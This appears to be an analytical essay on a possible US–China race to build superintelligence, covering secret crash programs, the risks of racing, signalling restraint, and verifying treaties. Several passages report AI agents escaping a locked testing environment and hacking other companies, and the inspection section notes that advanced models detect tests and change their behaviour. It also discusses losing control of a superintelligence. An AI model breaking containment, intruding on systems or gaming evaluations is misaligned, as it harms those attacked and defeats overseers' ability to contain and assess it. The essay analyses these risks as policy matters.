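China's government can direct power companies and builders, and it can stop newspapers from reporting on what they build. Its grid could also supply a large program more easily. According to Epoch AI, 30,000 MW of data centers would use about 2.5% of China's average power generation and about 5% of America's. American companies have to apply for permits, and local governments often publish the applications. An air quality permit may list every backup generator on a site. A program on a military base could avoid some of this paperwork, but reporters and members of Congress would still ask what was going on there.

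The United States has an advantage in keeping a program secret because it owns most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of a world total of about 20 million. A secret program with a million H100-equivalents would use about 7% of the American supply but more than a third of China's, and the resulting shortages in China would be hard to miss.

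Outsiders know much less about China's total, however. ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, a gap twice the size of Colossus 2. That gap doesn't mean two such sites could be missing from the maps, because some of the total is computing power that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, where a foreign owner may be able to see their usage, and much of the rest is in ordinary commercial data centers. But Beijing could stockpile a few hundred thousand domestic chips without changing anyone's estimate much.

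The United States could probably hide a larger program than China could, because its AI industry provides so much cover, but China could probably keep a program of the same size secret for longer, because fewer people would be free to talk about it. Neither could hide a program on the scale that Aschenbrenner described.

### What secrecy costs

Katzke and Futerman warn that the isolated computers and intense surveillance used to keep the project secret could deter the best researchers from joining. Many leading researchers at American labs were born abroad, a good share of them in China, and would have trouble getting a security clearance. The Manhattan Project did accept refugees from Europe, including Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

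Secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. When the physicist Leo Szilard tried in the 1930s to keep his ideas about chain reactions secret, British scientists found the notion "entirely alien", according to Physics Today (1976). They traditionally believed that interfering with open criticism would corrupt science as well as slow it. A program to build superintelligence would badly need that criticism. It could give security clearances to a few outside reviewers, but they would depend on the program for access and couldn't discuss their concerns with other experts.

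Even people inside a secret program may not learn what they need to know. FAS credits the Manhattan Project with pioneering or refining compartmentalization, which means telling each group only what its job requires. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how workers at Oak Ridge were separating uranium without knowing how it could start a chain reaction. A visitor from Los Alamos saw that they were handling it dangerously, and the army had to let Feynman explain some of the physics to them before they could make the plant safe. In a compartmentalized AI program, a team that saw a model behaving deceptively might not have permission to tell the team training its successor.

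When a program is secret, legislators lose most of their ability to check what the government is doing. The Federation of American Scientists traces secret budgets and minimal notice to Congress to the Manhattan Project. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in war contracts, began asking about the project's Hanford plant. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Truman got a full briefing on the bomb only in April 1945, after he had become president and would soon have to decide whether to use it.

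An AGI program would be harder to hide from Congress than the Manhattan Project was. Spending on the Manhattan Project's scale, about $100 billion a year today, would roughly equal the combined budget of all the US intelligence agencies. The government publishes that total every year. If it hid the program in the intelligence budget, it would have to explain why the total had doubled or stop publishing it, and Beijing could infer from either that something had changed.

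## Would a crash program make the country that runs it safer?

A crash program would probably make a country less safe if its rival is not already racing. If the rival is racing and nothing can stop it, the answer is much less clear, and some of the firmest critics of racing decline to give one.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, makes the fullest case against a crash program, and it does so by accepting what advocates of racing believe. Advocates believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that both beliefs are also reasons not to race. Their argument doesn't apply for people who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, but those people have no reason to race either.

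### The dangers that come with the prize

If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, an American program to build it would threaten China's survival, and China would have to act before the program finished. Katzke and Futerman think Chinese leaders might gamble on a limited attack rather than an all-out one, such as a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centers and chip factories, in the hope that Washington would rather lose its lead than start a nuclear war. Such attacks wouldn't break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Gathering the program at one guarded site for security could also make it easier to destroy. Some strategists want states to threaten such sabotage openly as a deterrent, which would create another path to war.

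Rendall and colleagues generally doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over AI, but they think a government might risk it if it could see that its rival's best AI was rapidly improving itself. Governments have taken large risks before. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's argument.

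The next danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires a lead over other countries' AI as well as their armies. Gradual progress would rarely produce such a lead, because rivals would keep up. Anyone who expects a decisive advantage should therefore also expect very rapid improvement, which is when control would be hardest. A method that worked on one system might fail on its far more capable successor, and there would be little time to find another. A system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that owns it. Katzke and Futerman argue that people who believe in a decisive advantage should consider loss of control more likely, and worse, than other people do. They take no position on how likely it is in general. Rendall and colleagues point out that some AI systems already knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them, and cite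 the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

Even an obedient superintelligence could end democracy at home by giving its few controllers so much power. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need principles that let it do the same. But an AI that can overrule its operators is harder to control, and nobody has worked out how to build one that refuses illegal orders and stays under control. A private company with a superintelligence would pose much the same threat, so this is mostly an argument against building one at all, though a crash program would add hurry and secrecy.

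*Against racing to AGI* adds two dangers that a country could still face years after winning the race. Repeated disruptions from AI could weaken societies until they collapsed. People could also hand more and more decisions to obedient AI systems until no human was really in charge.

Some of the dangers depend more than others on the belief in a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of RAND essays, James Fearon argues that AGI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear state. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right and China's leaders agree with him, China has less reason to attack. But the danger of losing control remains. As Mateusz notes, an AI might be able to wreck civilization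 even if it couldn't give one country reliable power over the others. The United States could therefore accept most of the risk of a race even if winning it would not bring a decisive advantage.

### Three ways to race without a war

Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions under which a state could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war, and they reject all three.

If China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, it would have no reason to attack, but it would also have no reason to race. Aschenbrenner expects China to realize what is at stake, and he wants the United States to be far ahead when it does. But his plan would require China not to notice until nearly the end, while Congress spent trillions of dollars on the program.

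A crash program would make the United States safer only if China remained unaware of how close the Americans were to AGI, and a full-scale program would be very hard to hide for long.

If China had a good chance of finishing first and knew it, it might choose to race rather than go to war. But it would have that chance only in a close race, where both countries would put almost everything they had into speed and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

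This last condition exposes a conflict within the case for racing. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead to allow time for safety work, but China would also see from that lead that it is going to lose.

### The 10 percent and the 20 percent

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a government might build superintelligence anyway. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The US government considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds because that carries the lower chance of disaster.

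The example counts only one danger of building. Suppose that racing raises the chance of losing control to 15% and adds a 5% chance of a ruinous war. If the two risks are independent, the chance of disaster is 1 − (0.85 × 0.95), or about 19%, and building is still barely better than holding back. Adding an independent 5% chance that someone uses the system to seize power at home raises the total to about 23%, which makes holding back the better choice for the United States. With these invented numbers, the decision depends on whether a government counts the end of its own democracy as a disaster.

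The answer also depends on how China responds to American restraint. If China saw an opportunity and its chance of building rose from 20% to 30%, the United States should build despite the 23% risk. If China was interested mainly because of the American program, its chance might fall to 5%, and even the original program, with its 10% risk, would be a mistake.

| Situation | Disaster if the US builds | China builds if the US holds back | Safer choice for the US |
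|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 20% | Build |
| Racing adds dangers | 23% | 20% | Hold back |
| Racing adds dangers; China exploits restraint | 23% | 30% | Build |
| Original risk; China loses interest | 10% | 5% | Hold back |

The example also treats human extinction as no worse for a government than Chinese dominance. When physicists working on the atomic bomb discussed whether a test might destroy the atmosphere, their colleague Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. If loss of control means extinction, and a Chinese program would have the same 10% chance of causing it, then holding back carries a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance, while building carries a 10% chance of extinction. Holding back is then the better choice if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance.

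Finally, the example begins when the United States is about to succeed. But Congress would have to decide on a crash program years earlier, when the country that started the race might still lose it, as Rendall and colleagues stress.

### What players did in simulated races

Katzke and Futerman support their warning about war by citing the war games in which the trailing side often used force against the leader. In the game, Intelligence Rising, two teams play states and two play AI companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide up their research effort, and they can keep their choices secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

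In the games, companies usually sided with their own governments. Clear winners were less common than the idea of a race implies, since several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time. Players stole one another's models or algorithms in nearly every game. Companies promised governments that they were working on safety, then often neglected it. Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between competitors, though players who signed agreements frequently cheated.

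After the games, the three people who ran them were more worried about a direct war over AI. They were also more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states.

These results are suggestive at best. The same three people designed the game, decided what happened when players tried something unusual, and wrote the paper. They filled in standard records for only 17 of the games. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to, so they may have been acting out stories they already knew. The game starts with everyone competing for advanced AI, so it can show how a race might go wrong but not whether an indifferent country would join one.

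### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the United States can be careful without losing its lead only if nobody is close behind. Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence in four years without a crash program, and China six months later. A crash program gets the Americans there in three years. If China does nothing new, the lead grows to 18 months. The Americans could stop just short of superintelligence, spend a year on safety and still finish six months ahead.

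That year could be worth more than any earlier one. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that safety researchers may need very capable systems to study, and that such systems could do some of the research. The precipice model also supports Aschenbrenner, because in it a leader with a big enough advantage takes every precaution.

But if China responds with a crash program that also saves it a year, the American lead is six months again, and both countries have lost a year of preparation. *Against racing to AGI* adds that when development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Laws and treaties take time too, and better AI does little to speed them up. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behavior, which are useful only if someone will halt development when a system fails them, and a program founded on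 the belief that second place is intolerable might not do so.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They write that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intended. They also note that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to intimidate or disarm China afterwards without unacceptable consequences.

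Mateusz asks what the United States would do with a lead that fell short of a decisive advantage. China would probably catch up soon, so the United States would have to use the lead quickly. In the 1950s it was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons but did not attack. If the United States were equally unwilling to attack China, or to cripple Chinese AI with a cyberattack, the lead would lose much of its value.

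The argument that a lead makes a country safer therefore holds only if a rival is close behind and determined to win. If China is content to follow, the United States can get the same year for safety work by slowing down. The main obstacle is then its own companies, which the government could restrain without racing China.

### Holding back does not bind anyone else

American restraint can't prevent China, or anyone else, from building superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues conclude in a RAND study that incentives will keep favoring speed until countries find ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. Until then, the least cautious developer may decide how much risk everyone faces. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

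The critics don't fully answer this. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, and the paper's own payoffs would favor racing in that case. The paper argues that such certainty is unrealistic, because a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same and may convince it that mutual restraint is impossible.

This reply depends heavily on China already racing. If China is indifferent to AGI, it has no program for American restraint to leave unchecked. It could still start one later, so the reply retains some force, but a Chinese program that might begin in three years is a stronger reason to watch closely and prepare than to race now.

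Private companies are a harder problem for the critics. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build AGI whether or not Congress funds a program, so rejecting one wouldn't by itself prevent superintelligence. If the companies' competition carried a 15% risk of disaster, a state project that merged them and cut the risk to 10% would make the country safer. Such a project would be close to Hammond's proposal for a Manhattan Project for safety, and the case for it doesn't depend on China being an enemy. The project would lose its advantage if the merger frightened China into a race.

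### Verification may fail

A treaty against building superintelligence would be dangerous if one side could cheat without the other noticing. Katzke and Futerman answer that inspections don't have to be perfect, and that the more dangerous racing is, the more uncertainty states should tolerate. In their example, if building superintelligence carries a 10% risk, restraint becomes worthwhile once treaty inspections cut the chance of a secret Chinese program from 20% to below 10%. If racing raises the risk of building to 23%, restraint is already the better choice when the chance of a secret program is 20%.

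That answer is less convincing if being deceived is worse than the example assumes. A state that fears permanent subjugation may demand near certainty that it isn't being deceived, however dangerous the race is.

AI is also harder to inspect than missiles. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centers. Companies now pursue AGI openly in large commercial data centers, so such a project would stand out less. Katzke and Futerman also admitted that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make it harder to detect.

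The risk of cheating on an agreement is greatest when the rival badly wants to win. If China were indifferent to the race, it would have little reason to run a secret program, though it might change its mind after signing.

### Could going faster be safer?

Sarah Kreps disagrees with the critics for a different reason. In her essay in the RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess what their rivals can do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks faster development would shorten the period before AGI. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and might avoid wars that begin with a misunderstanding.

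Unlike the other replies, this one applies even if the rival isn't already racing, because governments can misjudge an indifferent rival too. The United States overestimated the Soviet missile program for years. The reply depends on openness, however. Kreps assumes governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and estimates of computing power, and she wants them to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. She admits that China might prefer secrecy, which could put an open country at a disadvantage.

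A crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project would provide the speed without the openness. It would also make Chinese leaders less certain of American intentions, and Kreps wants to reduce that kind of uncertainty. Kreps assumes in her essay that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, as many specialists now think, the murky period will be short even without a crash program.

Miles Brundage, who wrote the next essay in the collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. In 2025 he noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers had only days or weeks with new models, while two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed releases for many months. He attributed part of the change to better testing methods and some of the rest to competition.

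*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new weapons that a rival develops with AI, rather than try to win a race or restrict the pace of AI. This strategy depends less on guessing what China wants, because the measures would be useful whether or not China was racing. Most of them would probably alarm China less than a crash program. Missile defenses might be an exception, because if they became good enough, China could mistake them for part of a plan to attack.

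## Can public talk of restraint prevent a race?

An American promise of restraint could keep China out of a race if the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it expected the other to. In that situation, an American vow to win could draw China in. The promise would not stop China from racing in a prisoner's dilemma, because China would race even if it believed the promise.

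But a trust dilemma also gives a state that plans to race a reason to promise restraint. In the corrected payoff table from Katzke and Futerman, such a state gets 2 points if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races. It will therefore say whatever makes the rival more likely to hold back, and a state that really means to hold back would say the same thing.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington will hold back, and will hold back itself only if it thinks that chance is at least 50%. If a sincere government would promise restraint 90% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time, a promise raises Beijing's estimate to only about 33%. A sacrifice is more convincing. If a sincere government would make one 60% of the time and an insincere one 10% of the time, a sacrifice raises the estimate to 72%, and Beijing holds back too.

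A government can also promise to hold back on the condition that its rival does too. This protects it from being the only one to stop, which makes the promise easier to give. But the government gives up nothing if the rival refuses, so the promise is weak evidence of what it intends. Two governments that make such promises may also wait indefinitely for each other to go first. A starting date helps, and so does a way to check that the other side has stopped.

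In the second half of 2026, people at American AI companies made several public statements about restraint. None of them spoke for the US government, which limits what Beijing could learn from their statements.

### The July letter

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman later said developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

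A week after the disclosure, employees of several leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) put the number of signers at 1,324 by August 2. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The signers of the frontier lab employees' open letter made no commitments. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace of development now. Signing carried little risk, since senior executives had signed too and few employees can have feared for their jobs. The request depended on other countries, because an international effort to pace AI would hardly work without China.

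### Amodei's September call

In September, Amodei went further in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

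Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and has since begun working with such evaluators. This step exposes a company's secrets to outsiders who can embarrass it, but it doesn't slow the company down. The other two steps place no burden on Anthropic until governments act. China would also be hard to persuade to accept the third, since it would have to cooperate with a country that is withholding chips from it.

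President Trump replied that reining in AI took only a smart president, according to a New York Times headline that Rendall and colleagues cite. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei thinks the accord encouraged steps similar to Anthropic's.

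Semafor reported that month that Chinese officials had dismissed the American calls to slow down. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration was interested in AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. When any country proposes restraint while only a few months ahead, its rival may conclude that the lead is shrinking and see more reason to press on.

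### Six weeks, or two days

On November 30 Amodei published the second essay, which outlined a law for the most advanced AI developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

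Anthropic had already delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". He writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over another American company, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. A commenter on the post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers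 from capabilities to safety.

The delay hurt Anthropic but seems to have done little to slow AI as a whole. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and its competitors didn't have to stop.

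The six weeks are the more relevant figure for judging whether Anthropic is sincere, because a company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to give up that time. But a Chinese planner wants to know whether the United States is holding back, and the country loses very little if OpenAI carries on while Anthropic waits. The planner also can't see the delay from outside Anthropic's data centers.

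The delay did not depend on anything China did. The proposed law is different, because its two waiting periods of 60 to 90 days could together take four to six months, which is most of the lead at the low end of Amodei's range. The real loss would be smaller, since people could keep working during the wait. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". American restraint under this plan therefore lasts only as long as the lead does, though Amodei does not state that condition.

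Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry has shaped its own regulation to serve its interests. Sacks has a point, because a large company can afford evaluators and audits more easily than a small one, and a leader benefits from rules that slow everyone behind it. But the waiting period would most hold back the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. The rules could also be worth having even if Anthropic's motives were selfish.

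Whether or not Sacks is right, the reply weakens the plan as a message to China, because a promise from an American company means less to Beijing if a presidential adviser treats it as a business tactic. The administration can make companies hold back. Earlier in 2026 it pressed Anthropic to disable access to two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. It has not applied similar pressure to slow training.

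### OpenAI's limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

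This pledge requires nothing of OpenAI until other companies agree. It doesn't name China's cooperation as a condition, but Chinese companies are close enough behind that a limit binding only American companies would soon let the Chinese ones take the lead. Neither the American nor the Chinese government had taken up the proposal by early December. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the proposal alongside Anthropic's plan under the heading "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

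OpenAI suggested using perplexity to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that can make a model more capable without improving its predictions.

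### What the governments agreed

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. They did so before the July letter, so the letter can't have caused the talks. In July, Paul Triolo told Reuters that he expected the two sides to try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

Economic officials met in New York before Xi's visit to Washington in September and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. During the visit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State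 Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are about AI far beyond human ability.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on November 10 that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In the same speech, he announced no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

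Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence without defining it, and Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

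None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, but the incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If American agents like those that hacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese company, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick call from Washington could explain what had happened. Such a call would be useful even if the countries were racing, though neither would learn from it whether the other was holding back.

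### What inspectors would have to check

Inspections could supply some of the trust that promises can't. Suppose again that Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington will hold back, and that inspectors would catch 80% of violations. If they find none, Beijing's estimate rises to 68%. If they would catch only half of violations and find none, it rises to 46%, just short of the even odds Beijing needs. The inspectors would also have to work quickly, because finding a violation after a fast takeoff would be too late.

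What they would look for depends on the promise.

| Promise | What inspectors would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a training run | What the largest groups of chips are computing, and since when | Training and serving customers look alike from outside |
| Wait before using a new model to build the next | How employees and AI agents use the model inside the company | Inspectors would need internal records of research |
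| Stay below an agreed level of ability | The strongest internal model, whether or not the public can use it | Developers can game tests, and models may behave differently during them |
| Run no secret program | Where advanced chips are and who controls them | Nobody can trace every chip |

The third promise may be the hardest to check. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. The most advanced models can also often detect tests and sometimes change their behavior in response, so inspectors may not see what the models can do.

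Anthropic's embedded evaluators come closest to what the second promise would require. But American companies would be very unlikely to give a Chinese official an employee's access to their research, and Chinese companies would be just as unlikely to give it to an American. A neutral body could inspect both sides and report only whether each had kept its promise. The two governments would first have to agree on definitions of the kind that Triolo expected and that Trump and Xi left open in Shenzhen. They would also have to trust the body's staff not to pass on what they learned.

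### Do warnings advertise the prize?

The July letter asked for restraint, but Mowshowitz thought it clearly showed that many employees of the major labs expected automated AI research to accelerate soon. A reader in Beijing could draw the same conclusion and decide that China should hurry. Critics can therefore object that safety warnings advertise superintelligence at least as much as race talk does, because the people giving them know the technology and seem frightened by it.

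Unlike race talk, warnings make superintelligence look harder to keep under control. Suppose Beijing values superintelligence under its own control at 100 points, and a crash program would take resources worth 7 points and pay off only if takeoff is fast. If Beijing sees a 5% chance of fast takeoff, the expected benefit is 5 points, so it doesn't start the program. Race talk that raises its estimate to 10% makes the program worth starting.

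A warning might raise the chance of fast takeoff by as much, but it would also raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of losing control. Beijing should still stay out of the race once it puts that chance above 15% if losing control would be as bad as success would be good, or above 3% if losing control would be nine times as bad.

Warnings about superintelligence can persuade Beijing to hold back only if Chinese leaders think nobody else will build it. If they expect the Americans to build it anyway, staying out won't protect them from an American system that escapes control. They would learn from the warnings how powerful superintelligence could be, but the danger would give them little reason to hold back. The objection that warnings encourage a race is therefore strongest against companies that warn about superintelligence and keep working toward it. Amodei openly does both, describing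 AI's benefits as incredible and its risks as serious.

China's reaction so far gives the objection only limited support. The Party journal's November article on an "intelligence explosion" called for international governance rather than a national program. But the article isn't conclusive, since Beijing would have reason to publish it even if some officials had privately concluded that China should pursue one.

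A company could try to warn of danger without advertising its models by publishing its failures and leaving out what the models can do. OpenAI's disclosure in July shows how hard that would be. To explain what had gone wrong, OpenAI had to reveal that its agents could break out of a locked test environment and break into other companies' computers.
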